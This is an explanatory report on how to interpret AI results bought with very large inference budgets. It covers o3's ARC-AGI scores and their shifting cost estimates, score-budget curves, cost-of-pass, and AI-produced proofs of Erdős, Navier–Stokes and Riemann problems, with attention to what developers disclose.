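# High-Budget AI Results: Existence Proofs or Evidence of Practical Capability?

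## An expensive score and two ways to read it

A high-budget AI result is a score or a solved problem obtained by letting a model use far more computing on each task than ordinary use involves. The term also covers results whose developer did not disclose the budget, if it was probably very large. This computing is separate from training, which happens before the model is released. Each use of the model also takes processing, because the model writes its answer in word fragments called tokens and must compute each one. The inference budget is the number of tokens, or the money or time, that a model may spend on one task. It was tiny for most of the short history of chatbots, but that changed in 2024 with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer and often do better the more they write.

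Some people take an expensive AI success as proof that a capability is reachable and will soon be cheap. Others attribute the success to search and selection, and think it is poor evidence of what the model does for a customer who pays the normal price. A test from December 2024 provided evidence for both views.

### OpenAI's o3 on the ARC puzzles

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3. The same day, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, published the model's scores in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). François Chollet, a computer scientist and co-founder of ARC Prize, had made the 1,000 puzzles by hand. Each one shows a few examples of one grid of coloured squares turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no prior knowledge,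 and the average person solves about 85% of them.

Language models had done very badly at them. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* reprinted a list of past scores compiled by Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder: 0% for GPT-3 in 2020, 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, then 32% to about 50% for the stronger versions of o1, o3's predecessor.

ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 "semi-private" puzzles. It does not publish these puzzles, but testing a model that runs on OpenAI's servers requires sending them there. At OpenAI's direction, it used two settings, which differed in the number of attempts per puzzle. An attempt is one independent run of a model on a task, from the statement of the task to a submitted answer.

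| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens, all 100 puzzles | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| Higher | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |

ARC Prize reported that the larger setting used about 172 times as much computing as the smaller one. Dividing the tokens by the attempts gives roughly 56,000 per attempt in both settings, so the extra computing went into more attempts rather than longer ones. One answer then had to be chosen from 1,024 attempts. This report calls whatever makes that choice the selector, which can be a proof checker, a test suite, a vote, another model or a person. ARC Prize did not describe o3's selector, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), understood it to be a vote in which the most common answer won.

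OpenAI had also trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, or 300 of 400 puzzles by Mitchell's count. ARC Prize had no version trained without these puzzles to compare, so nobody outside OpenAI could work out how many of the points came from this training. ARC Prize's later *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) loosely gives the share as 75% of the whole dataset, but the original page is more specific and matches Mitchell's count. The 2025 analysis also calls the tested model "o3-preview", because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

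### What one puzzle cost

ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle to solve the same kind of task. The model's cost is much harder to determine. ARC Prize multiplies the known number of tokens o3-preview produced by a price per token, but o3-preview never had a price of its own, so ARC Prize has always taken the price from elsewhere and has changed it twice. The prices per million tokens in the first two rows below, and the $34,000, are calculated from ARC Prize's token counts; the last row uses ARC Prize's stated price.

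| Price basis | Price per million tokens | Lower setting, per puzzle | Higher setting, per puzzle | Higher setting relative to a $5 human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | about $3,400 | 680 times |
| Price of o1-pro, March 2025 | about $600 | $200 | about $34,000 | 6,800 times |
| Price of o3-pro, December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 | 910 times |

The $3,400 in the top row was uncertain from the start. ARC Prize's page at first listed the cost of the higher setting as not available and gave only the factor of 172, as Willison (2024) recorded on the day in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. Outsiders therefore estimated it by multiplying the lower setting's cost by 172. For the benchmark's 400 public puzzles, where the lower setting had cost $6,677, Willison got a ballpark of $1.15 million. But ARC Prize's token counts for those puzzles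 are 111 million at the lower setting and 9.5 billion at the higher, a ratio of about 86, which would halve his figure.

On 24 March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Knoop's reason was that o1-pro was closer to o3 in how much computing it used per question. The press reported the change around the start of April and rounded the result down, as in the Sherwood News headline *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. The higher run also disappeared from ARC Prize's leaderboard, which shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Ord (2025), a philosopher who had argued that o3's extreme costs made it less impressive than it looked, remarked that people had told him the price would soon fall, but it had instead risen tenfold.

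The $4,560 figure dates from 10 December 2025, when ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price. One row of its table seems to have missed the update. The lower setting on the public puzzles is still listed at $167 each, which matches the o1-pro price. At o3-pro's $80 per million tokens, it would be about $22. The two public rows therefore make the higher setting look 11 times as expensive as the lower, but based on token counts, it cost 86 times as much.

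The cost ratio is the cost of having a model do a task divided by the cost of having a human do it. On all three price bases, the ratio for the higher setting is in the hundreds or thousands, and even the lower setting cost at least four times what a person did. So o3-preview was uneconomic at these puzzles whichever price is used. But the exact price matters a great deal when measuring how fast the cost of such a result falls afterwards. A price drop measured from $34,000 looks ten times as large as one measured from $3,400, even though both prices are for the same computation. These are also list prices or guesses at them, not what the run cost OpenAI.

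### A score is a point on a curve

The two o3 scores are points on a score-budget curve, which plots a model's score on a task or benchmark against its inference budget. The score rose by 11.8 percentage points for about 172 times the spending, or roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase. Measured in points gained, the extra spending looks like a very poor bargain. Measured in failures, it cut the share of unsolved puzzles by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%, which for some uses is worth a lot of money.

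Many such curves reach a plateau, where more spending no longer raises the score noticeably. Two points are too few to tell whether a plateau is near, and ARC Prize wrote only that performance improves with computing "at least up to this level". About 9% of the puzzles in the public set stayed unsolved after 1,024 attempts, although people find them straightforward, which hints at a limit. On ARC Prize's current *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the lines that join one model's results at different levels of reasoning effort typically level off.

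The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran recent models at a wide range of budgets in 2026. *More compute, more capability*, its account of the work, shows that scores levelled off on some tests and kept rising on others. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model reached its plateau within the usual budget. On AISI's own set of narrow hacking tasks, the success rate kept climbing, and models solved around 8% of the tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. If a curve is still rising when the evaluator stops, the reported score is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. AISI also distinguishes serial computing, in which a model can explore and fix its mistakes during one long run, from parallel computing, which is split across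 many separate runs. The increase from 6 attempts to 1,024 was parallel.

If a score depends on the budget, there are several ways to boil the curve down to a number, and they can point in different directions. Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, went through them in a July 2026 note, *Metrics of Agent Ability*. Two of them matter most here, and an invented example keeps them apart. Suppose an older and a newer model take the same benchmark at five budgets:

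| Budget per task | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | 40% |
| $10 | 40% | 60% |
| $100 | 60% | 75% |
| $1,000 | 70% | 85% |
| $10,000 | 71% | 88% |

Evaluators usually report benchmark scores at a fixed budget. At $10 per task, the newer model scores 60% and the older one 40%, a gain of 20 points. This one number is enough if scores level off early, but it misleads if they keep rising well beyond the chosen budget, which may be arbitrary. Evaluators sometimes cap the budget on purpose, because with more to spend every model would pass nearly every task and the benchmark would no longer distinguish between them.

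Models can also be compared by the spend needed to reach a fixed score. The fixed-result price is the lowest cost, at a given date, of reaching a given score or solving a given task. The older model needs $100 per task to reach 60% and the newer one needs $10, so the price of that result has fallen tenfold. A fixed-result price exists only for results that some model can reach. The older model has no price for a score of 85%, because it is stuck at about 70%, where another $9,000 adds one point.

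Cunningham's note explains why both numbers are needed. If each new model did exactly what the last one did at a tenth of the cost, the curve would shift left and the price of a fixed result would capture all of the progress. He sees some reason to believe that new models also reach some scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any budget. The newer model in the invented example both lowers the price of earlier results and reaches new scores. Its developer could truthfully announce 88%, while a customer who spends a dollar gets 40%.

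He also discusses the score at the practical plateau, which many evaluators report but which has no definite value if the curve never flattens. Another caution in the note applies directly to o3. Spending should include everything the result required, not only the model's tokens, so if a person has to pick out the right answer, that person's time counts too.

Such arguments have gained some acceptance. After the o3 test, ARC Prize decided to require that every reported score include its cost. In a 2026 talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown proposed replacing single benchmark numbers with curves showing how performance changes with the amount of computing used. He also proposed updating companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic high-budget use.

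### Two readings of the same score

Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's analysis of o3, fairly represents the existence-proof reading. (An existence proof here is a demonstration that some system can do a thing at some price, with no claim about how often or how cheaply.) He had long argued that language models mostly fetch and apply patterns they have memorised, and he treated o3 as a break with that. His main argument was that spending alone could not explain the score. Scaling up the older GPT models had brought them to 5%, while crude programs that enumerate possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier, and he argued that no amount of extra computing would have lifted GPT-4 to o3's level. He concluded that o3 had a new ability, which he took to be recombining what it knows when it meets an unfamiliar problem. He granted that a person was much cheaper, but he expected cost-performance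 to improve dramatically over months and years, and told readers to "plan for these capabilities to become competitive with human work".

He did not call o3 general intelligence. It failed some very easy puzzles, and early tests suggested it might score under 30% on the next version of the benchmark even with a large amount of computing, while a smart person would score over 95%.

Mitchell reads the result as search and selection. She called o3's performance "quite amazing" but objected that it sidestepped what had made the benchmark interesting. Chollet's design assumed a solver that had little or no training on the puzzles, saw a few examples of each, and used computing sparingly. OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 puzzles and then let it attempt each test puzzle 1,024 times. On social media she called this brute force, but she later withdrew the phrase because a trained model generates every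 attempt and does not try things blindly. She settled on heuristic search, in which a good but imperfect guide decides where to look.

Her deeper doubt was about generalisation. She recalled a neural network that had learned to play the video game Breakout extremely well, but whose performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. This suggests it had never learned anything like the concept of a paddle. A model that gives the right grid for one puzzle might similarly fail on a variant, or on the same idea in another setting, and an accuracy score cannot rule this out.

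Chollet and Mitchell both described o3 as searching for its answers. Chollet supposed that it explored many possible chains of reasoning, guided by a second model that evaluated them, and this was what impressed him. Mitchell saw the search as a reason to ask whether the test still measured abstraction. Neither could know whether o3 searched, because OpenAI had not explained how the model worked. Mitchell cites Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the talk of tree search was misguided and that o3 might be just one language model producing text. Chollet and Mitchell disagree mainly about what will happen to the price and how far o3's skill extends beyond the puzzles.

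Both can be right on those points, because Chollet's forecast is about what people will be able to buy later and Mitchell's doubts are about what the score measured in December 2024. Later results give some support to each. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reported that within about a year a newer OpenAI model had scored 90.5% on the same benchmark, at a cost that OpenAI said was roughly 390 times lower. But the o3 that customers could buy in April 2025 had scored only 41% and 53% at its low and medium settings.

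### The existence-proof argument in five premises

People who cite an expensive result as a sign of things to come rarely spell out the steps. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. The system solved the task.
2. The success was genuine and repeatable.
3. The means of picking the right answer will be there in use.
4. The price will fall to a practical level soon.
5. The task stands for work people want done.

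Therefore people will soon have this capability in their ordinary work. This conclusion is about practical capability, meaning what a model does reliably, at a price users would pay, on tasks as they occur in use. An existence proof needs only the first premise. The conclusion also needs the other four, and each can fail while the rest hold. If each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about one in three. The conclusion may still be true even if a premise fails, for instance if a different method solves the task at a low price. The following sections test the premises against the evidence up to December 2026, which in the o3 case supports some premises better than others.

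The claim that the system solved the task is about as secure as such claims get, because ARC Prize is independent of OpenAI, ran the test itself and had the answers.

It is less clear whether the success was genuine and repeatable. It was genuine if the model worked out the answers without remembering them or exploiting a flaw in the test, and repeatable if the same system would succeed again. The semi-private puzzles make plain memorisation unlikely, though practising on 300 training puzzles may have taught the model a good deal about the kinds of rule that come up. Mitchell thought 100 puzzles were too few for strong conclusions. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the o3 on sale would not offer the same level of computing, so outsiders could not simply rerun the test.

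Readers can easily overlook how the right answer is picked from many attempts. If o3's selector was a vote, it didn't need an answer key, which is encouraging. But voting works only when separate attempts can give the same answer. Two grids of coloured squares can match exactly, while 1,024 drafts of a legal brief would all differ, so no draft would be the most common. Some cost estimates also assume that the right answer can be picked out. Cunningham describes a measure called cost-of-pass, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. An attempt that costs $1 and works one time in fifty has a cost-of-pass of $50. That $50 buys a correct answer only if someone or something can recognise it among the forty-nine others at no extra charge.

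How far the price had to fall depends on the score one wants. To match a human paid $5 per task, the 75.7% result had to become about five times cheaper on ARC Prize's current price basis, and the 87.5% result about 900 times cheaper. A forecaster would also want to know whether "soon" means months or years, since Chollet wrote of both.

For ARC, the weakest premise is that the task represents real work. Nobody has a use for solved ARC puzzles. Chollet designed them to test the ability to handle novelty, and he has said repeatedly that passing the benchmark does not amount to general intelligence. The premise is much stronger for other high-budget results, because a mathematical theorem or a working software exploit has value, or does damage, the first time a model produces it, whatever it cost.

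## What a single expensive success proves

The argument's first two premises are that the system solved the task and that the success was genuine and repeatable. Mathematics is a good place to test them. AI systems solved several famous open problems in 2026, and computer programs checked most of the proofs.

An existence proof has an exact form: there is a system, a budget and a task such that the system, spending that budget, produced a correct answer at least once. People who cite an expensive result usually want to claim more, and there are four claims they might be making:

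1. Possible at some price: some system has produced a correct answer once, at a finite cost.
2. Possible at a price someone would pay: the whole cost, including the failures, is below what the answer is worth to somebody.
3. Repeatable at a known rate: the same system, run again with a stated budget, succeeds in a known share of attempts.
4. Usable in practice: the system has practical capability, the conclusion of the five-premise argument, and customers can tell which of its answers are right.

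A capability that is usable in practice has all the other properties, but a result can have a known success rate without a price someone would pay, or the reverse. o3-preview solved 87.5% of its ARC puzzles, so its success rate is known, but nobody with puzzles to solve would pay the price. OpenAI did pay for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, described below, but it reported only one success, so the success rate is unknown.

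### A random typist with a perfect checker

Suppose a machine types characters at random and a perfect checker flags every valid proof. Given unlimited time, the machine will type a proof of any theorem that has one. It can therefore prove the theorem with a large enough budget, even though it has no mathematical ability and all the knowledge is in the checker.

Random typing would eventually produce any proof, but almost certainly not within a budget that people could actually spend. A 100-character proof typed on a 50-key keyboard is one of about 10^170 possible strings. A machine that typed and checked 10^24 strings a second would take around 10^146 seconds on average to find it, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. A system that succeeds within a realistic budget, even one of millions of dollars, therefore has some ability that random typing lacks.

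How much a single success proves about a system's capability depends on the number of attempts. If the system succeeded once in ten independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least about 0.5%. If it succeeded once in 10,000, that lower bound falls to about 0.0005%. If the developer doesn't report the number of attempts, the success shows outsiders little more than that the system does better than random typing. Even beating random typing is hard on some tasks because the set of possible answers is small, which is why crude programs did so well on ARC puzzles.

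### One solved problem from an unstated number

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best known arrangements gave a number that grows only slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

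Nine outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a shorter version of it, so the claim that the system solved the problem is secure. Their companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues), reports that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. "One shot" describes the attempt that produced this text and leaves open how many other attempts there were.

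After verifying the proof, OpenAI took the measurement that would help most by running its models on the same problem with varying amounts of computing and recording how often they succeeded. It published the results as a chart, but the text of the announcement gives neither the success rates nor a price. *LLM Solves 80 Year Old Math Problem* (2026), a chart note from the energy-policy group EPRINC, puts the solution at roughly $1,000 and 32 hours of computing but doesn't explain where these numbers came from.

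Even if the $1,000 is right, it may cover only the run that worked. OpenAI tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but did not give the collection's size in its announcement. If there were 100 problems, each attempt cost $1,000, and only this one succeeded, the solution cost $100,000.

### Cost per try and cost per success

Google DeepMind disclosed the size of its collection. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system that writes proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which proofs are written as code, and its compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows. In the simplest version of the system, a language model drafts a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. The full version runs ten such provers at once. They share a pool of partial proofs, which other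 models rank by how promising they are, and can send small steps to AlphaProof, an older DeepMind prover.

The team ran the full version on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had translated into Lean by February 2026, with a limit of 3,000 rounds per statement. It solved 9 (2.5%). It also proved 44 (9%) of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

The paper's abstract gives the cost of the Erdős results as "a few hundred dollars" per problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues calculated this figure by rerunning the agents on the nine solved problems and averaging the cost of the successful runs. They acknowledge that it omits much of the cost of discovery, since finding out which of the 353 problems were tractable was itself a large investment. They use the figure to show what it would take to reproduce their work, and it is appropriate for that purpose.

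The headline figure of $300 is the wrong one for somebody with a fresh list of open problems, because it leaves out the failed searches. If each of the 353 searches had cost $300, the total would have been $105,900, or about $11,800 for each of the nine solutions, which is 39 times the headline figure. The real total was probably higher, because a successful search stops when it finds the proof, while a failed one runs to the limit. The table keeps the successful searches at $300 and varies the assumed cost of the 344 failures.

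| Assumed cost of a failed search | Total for 353 problems | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $105,900 | $11,800 |
| $1,000 | $346,700 | $38,500 |
| $3,000 | $1,034,700 | $115,000 |

Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, notes with Adamczewski in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the system unambiguously resolved four. For some of the others, it settled only certain parts or a variant. With four solutions instead of nine, the $105,900 comes to about $26,500 each.

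Averaging over successes also leaves out problems that a system spends money on but never solves, though these ought to raise the average. *h1* (2026), a paper on a different automated prover, adopts the same measure so that its costs are comparable with DeepMind's. All of h1's attempts at Erdős problem 125 ran into Lean's time limit, so the problem has no cost figure under this measure.

The OEIS conjectures show the same gap at lower prices. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested ordinary language models on the same 492 conjectures, with a few simple tools and a $50 budget for each conjecture. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 147 (30%), at an average cost of $10 per resolved conjecture. DeepMind's team told him that its average was also about $10. But no resolved conjecture in his test cost more than $47, so these averages leave out the failures too. If the other 345 attempts each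 reached the $50 cap, the Opus run cost about $18,700, or $127 per resolved conjecture. That is still cheap, although most of these conjectures have probably received little attention from mathematicians.

### Measuring how often it works

*FrontierMath Erdős* comes closest to measuring repeatability. Bloom picked 68 open conjectures for their interest and difficulty, and five models got one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. The GPT-6 Astra run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution.

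Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some of them with larger budgets. Across all attempts it resolved five conjectures:

| Problem | Successes | Cost of each successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These rates are rough because the attempts differed in budget and set-up. They still separate problems 74 and 126, which this model solves reliably, from problems 548 and 571, which it solves less reliably, even though a single announced success would have looked equally impressive for any of them. One success in three attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%. The cost also varies a good deal by luck, since one of the model's disproofs of problem 74 cost almost six times as much as another.

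Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures produced nothing. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five solutions. If OpenAI had announced only the cheapest disproof of problem 74, the reported cost of solving an open Erdős problem would have been $47.

### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger result. An internal model proved that a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Mathematicians had long wondered whether smooth flows could break down this way under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof settles one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize.

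OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives more numbers than most such announcements. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and took about 88 hours from when the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. The work on this problem used about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI had also started agents on the other open Millennium problems and a few others, and the whole effort used about 300 billion.

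OpenAI gave no exact price, but its executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison worked out that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At the same price, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Both estimates are rough, because the work was done by a stronger, unreleased model with no public price. By these estimates, the whole search cost only 2.3 times as much as the success itself, compared with 39 times in the AlphaProof Nexus example. The ratio was lower partly because OpenAI's staff monitored progress on the problems and moved agents to the one where they were making headway.

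The Navier–Stokes proof was possible at a price OpenAI was willing to pay, apparently more than the prize is worth. Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who proposed replacing single scores with curves, called it a "very expensive process" in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. We don't know whether the result can be repeated. OpenAI reported no second run, and outsiders cannot try one because the agents ran on a model that is not available to the public, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

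Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but he did not disclose how much of Anthropic's computing he had used. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that he released millions of lines of Lean code and put the length of the proof at more than 250,000 pages. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library then verified the proof. A 2026 post on the blog Grey Enlightenment, which argues that an ordinary $200-a-month subscription would not have been enough, calls the missing computing figure central to understanding how the proof was possible.

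Some people will reply that none of this matters because a computer-checked proof is valid whatever it cost, and they are right about the theorem. Lean checks a proof the same way wherever it came from, and once the proof exists, every mathematician can use the result without paying for the search again. Because the result is a permanent public good, spending millions on it is much easier to justify than spending millions on an ARC puzzle.

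But the reply doesn't establish what the system can do, because Lean would also accept a valid proof from the random typist. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how anyone found it. Judging the system's ability requires knowing the budget, the number of attempts and the human contribution, which are the details developers most often leave out.

### Why failure proves less

Three months before the Riemann proof, Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It still did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related result.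 Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, and Claude raised this to 67.2%.

Anyone who treated this August attempt as a measure of what AI could do would have been badly wrong by November, as most forecasters were. One working combination of model, budget, instructions and people is enough to show that a task is possible, but showing that it is impossible would require every combination to fail, and this attempt tested only one. Its two sessions used 31 million output tokens, while OpenAI used about 4,000 times as many on Navier–Stokes.

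We can't conclude that a larger budget made the difference, because several other things also changed. Alpöge is an expert who had helped to validate the August result. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account at length. In it, he says that he guided the two of them from a simplified "toy" setting to the right analogous situation, and that Claude then far outpaced him near the end. His timeline also starts with a mathematical result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, two months after the failure. Anthropic had written in August that it did not expect Claude's techniques from the failed attempt to lead to a proof.

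Repeated failures help estimate a model's success rate. When GPT-6 Astra fails in all 172 attempts on 56 conjectures, its average success rate on them, at those budgets, is very probably below 2% per attempt. That estimate is useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for another attempt, but the rate could be higher with a later model, a larger budget or a better-informed user.

### What a developer has to disclose

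In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that people announce AI's successes but keep quiet about its failures, and that the costs, the extent of human guidance and the overlap with earlier literature are often unclear. His complaints imply that a result is an existence proof of something definite only if the developer discloses the budget, the number of tries, the human help, the checks for contamination and how the answer was verified.

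The budget should include failed attempts and list the prices used. Even careful evaluators can get the prices wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom first metered GPT-6 Astra at an older model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published the new ones. The real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost about $550. After the correction, they found that one of the model's solutions had cost $405 and removed it, which lowered the score from three to two.

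The number of tries is useful only if it is clear what counts as a success and as a problem tried. In one project, experts assessed AI answers to a set of 700 Erdős conjectures and counted 13 successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, because the 13 include answers the AI had found in existing papers, and the 700 were listed as open in a database without anyone confirming that each one was.

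When people help an AI get a result, the result is an existence proof for the AI and those people together. OpenAI's staff told some groups of agents to prove the Navier–Stokes conjecture and others to disprove it. When about 100 agents solved a simpler version without viscosity, the staff gave that solution to the others, and later they shared the best ideas between groups. They also switched to a newer version of the model partway through. The system that succeeded was therefore a model and a team of researchers who knew what to look for. In the Riemann case, the system included a leading number theorist.

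Contamination means that the answer, or a large part of it, was already in the model's training data. Choosing open problems rules out copying a complete solution, but a model can still assemble one from known pieces, which can make it hard to judge how much of the result is new. Contamination is also a concern in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, which its staff began after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumours turned out to be about work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University on a related problem. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen that work before its release. It thought it unlikely that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but could not rule it out.

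Verification matters most when the answers are in ordinary prose. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that in a DeepMind sweep of Erdős problems, only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct". Lean removes most of this uncertainty, but a checker can only confirm the statement that someone typed in. DeepMind's system twice found a proof that relied on an unintended meaning of "density". After people corrected the statements, the system solved those versions too. Results can also depend on the checker. When Adamczewski ran a second one over everything that Claude Opus 4.8 had submitted, the model's total fell from 147 to 144. The second checker rejected solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and it accepted two proofs that the first had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources.

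## How much of the score is search and selection

Spending heavily on a theorem makes sense because Lean can reject a thousand wrong proofs with very little compute. The argument's third premise is that a way to pick the right answer will also be available in practical use, but most work has no checker like Lean. How much this premise matters depends on how a larger budget raises the score.

### What a larger budget buys

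A developer can let the model work longer on one attempt, run more attempts, or both. If there is more than one attempt, a selector has to pick the answer, which may also cost money.

A longer attempt is more likely to succeed because the model can fix its mistakes as it goes. Many tasks also seem to require a minimum number of tokens. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any successful run had used with the time a skilled person would need. The token count rose roughly in proportion to that time, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. If a task needs two million tokens, a hundred attempts that each stop at 100,000 will probably all fail.

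More attempts also raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1−p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−p)^N. With p = 2% and 200 attempts, that chance is 98%.

This only means that a right answer is probably somewhere in the pile. On average the pile holds four right answers and 196 wrong ones, and what the user gets depends on the selector. Suppose each attempt costs $2, and a checker stops the search at the first answer it accepts:

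| Selector | Chance that the chosen answer is right | Average spending |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick from all 200 | 2% | $400 |
| Perfect checker | 98% | about $100 |
| Checker that wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers | about 67% | about $67 |

The $100 is the cost-of-pass, c/p, where c is the cost of one attempt and p is the chance that it succeeds. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 50 here. Searching with the faulty checker costs less only because the search often stops early at a wrong answer. Each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a right answer that the checker accepts and a 0.98% chance of producing a wrong one that it accepts, so about a third of the accepted answers are wrong.

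A checker's 1% error rate matters more as right answers get rarer. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, an answer the checker accepts is right just 9% of the time. Large budgets are most useful on tasks where single attempts rarely succeed, so those tasks also need the most accurate checkers.

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure to compare models with each other and with human experts. Their main results leave out the cost of checking answers, and they show how this can mislead. They told a small model to answer four-option science questions at random. Its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002 a question, while the best real model's was about $8. The $8 includes paying an expert for questions the model couldn't solve, whereas the guesser never needs the expert because it is right one time in four. The guesser looks 40,000 times cheaper, but it is useless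 to anyone who doesn't already know the answers.

If checking each answer costs v, the expected cost of a success becomes (c+v)/p. In the $2 example, if checking each answer takes $10 of a person's time, the expected cost rises from $100 to $600.

Majority voting needs no checker, but it means paying for several answers to every question. Erol and colleagues tested votes among three and four answers on six benchmarks, using non-reasoning models, and voting did not lower the cost of a right answer on any benchmark.

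These formulas all apply to one problem at a time, so a benchmark's average success rate isn't enough to predict how much extra attempts will help. With an average of 2%, every problem might have a 2% chance of being solved, in which case 200 attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. Or the model might always solve 2% of the problems and never solve the rest, in which case 200 attempts would solve no more than one would. Real benchmarks are in between, with success rates spread over several orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in attempts brings in problems with success rates about ten times lower, which is why scores often rise by a similar number of points for each tenfold increase in spending.

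### Ten thousand attempts without a checker

*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts can improve results by running models up to 10,000 times on each problem. Those models are long obsolete, but repeated attempts still work the same way.

"Large Language Monkeys" defines coverage as the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Coverage rose with the number of attempts on all five of its benchmarks. Gemma-2B, a very small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs and requests from software projects, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. METR's note on metrics cites a longer search by AlphaCode, an older programming system, whose score rose from nearly 0% to over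 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

The 56% score came from selecting answers with the same tests the benchmark uses to grade them, so comparing it with another system's single attempt is a bit unfair to the other system.

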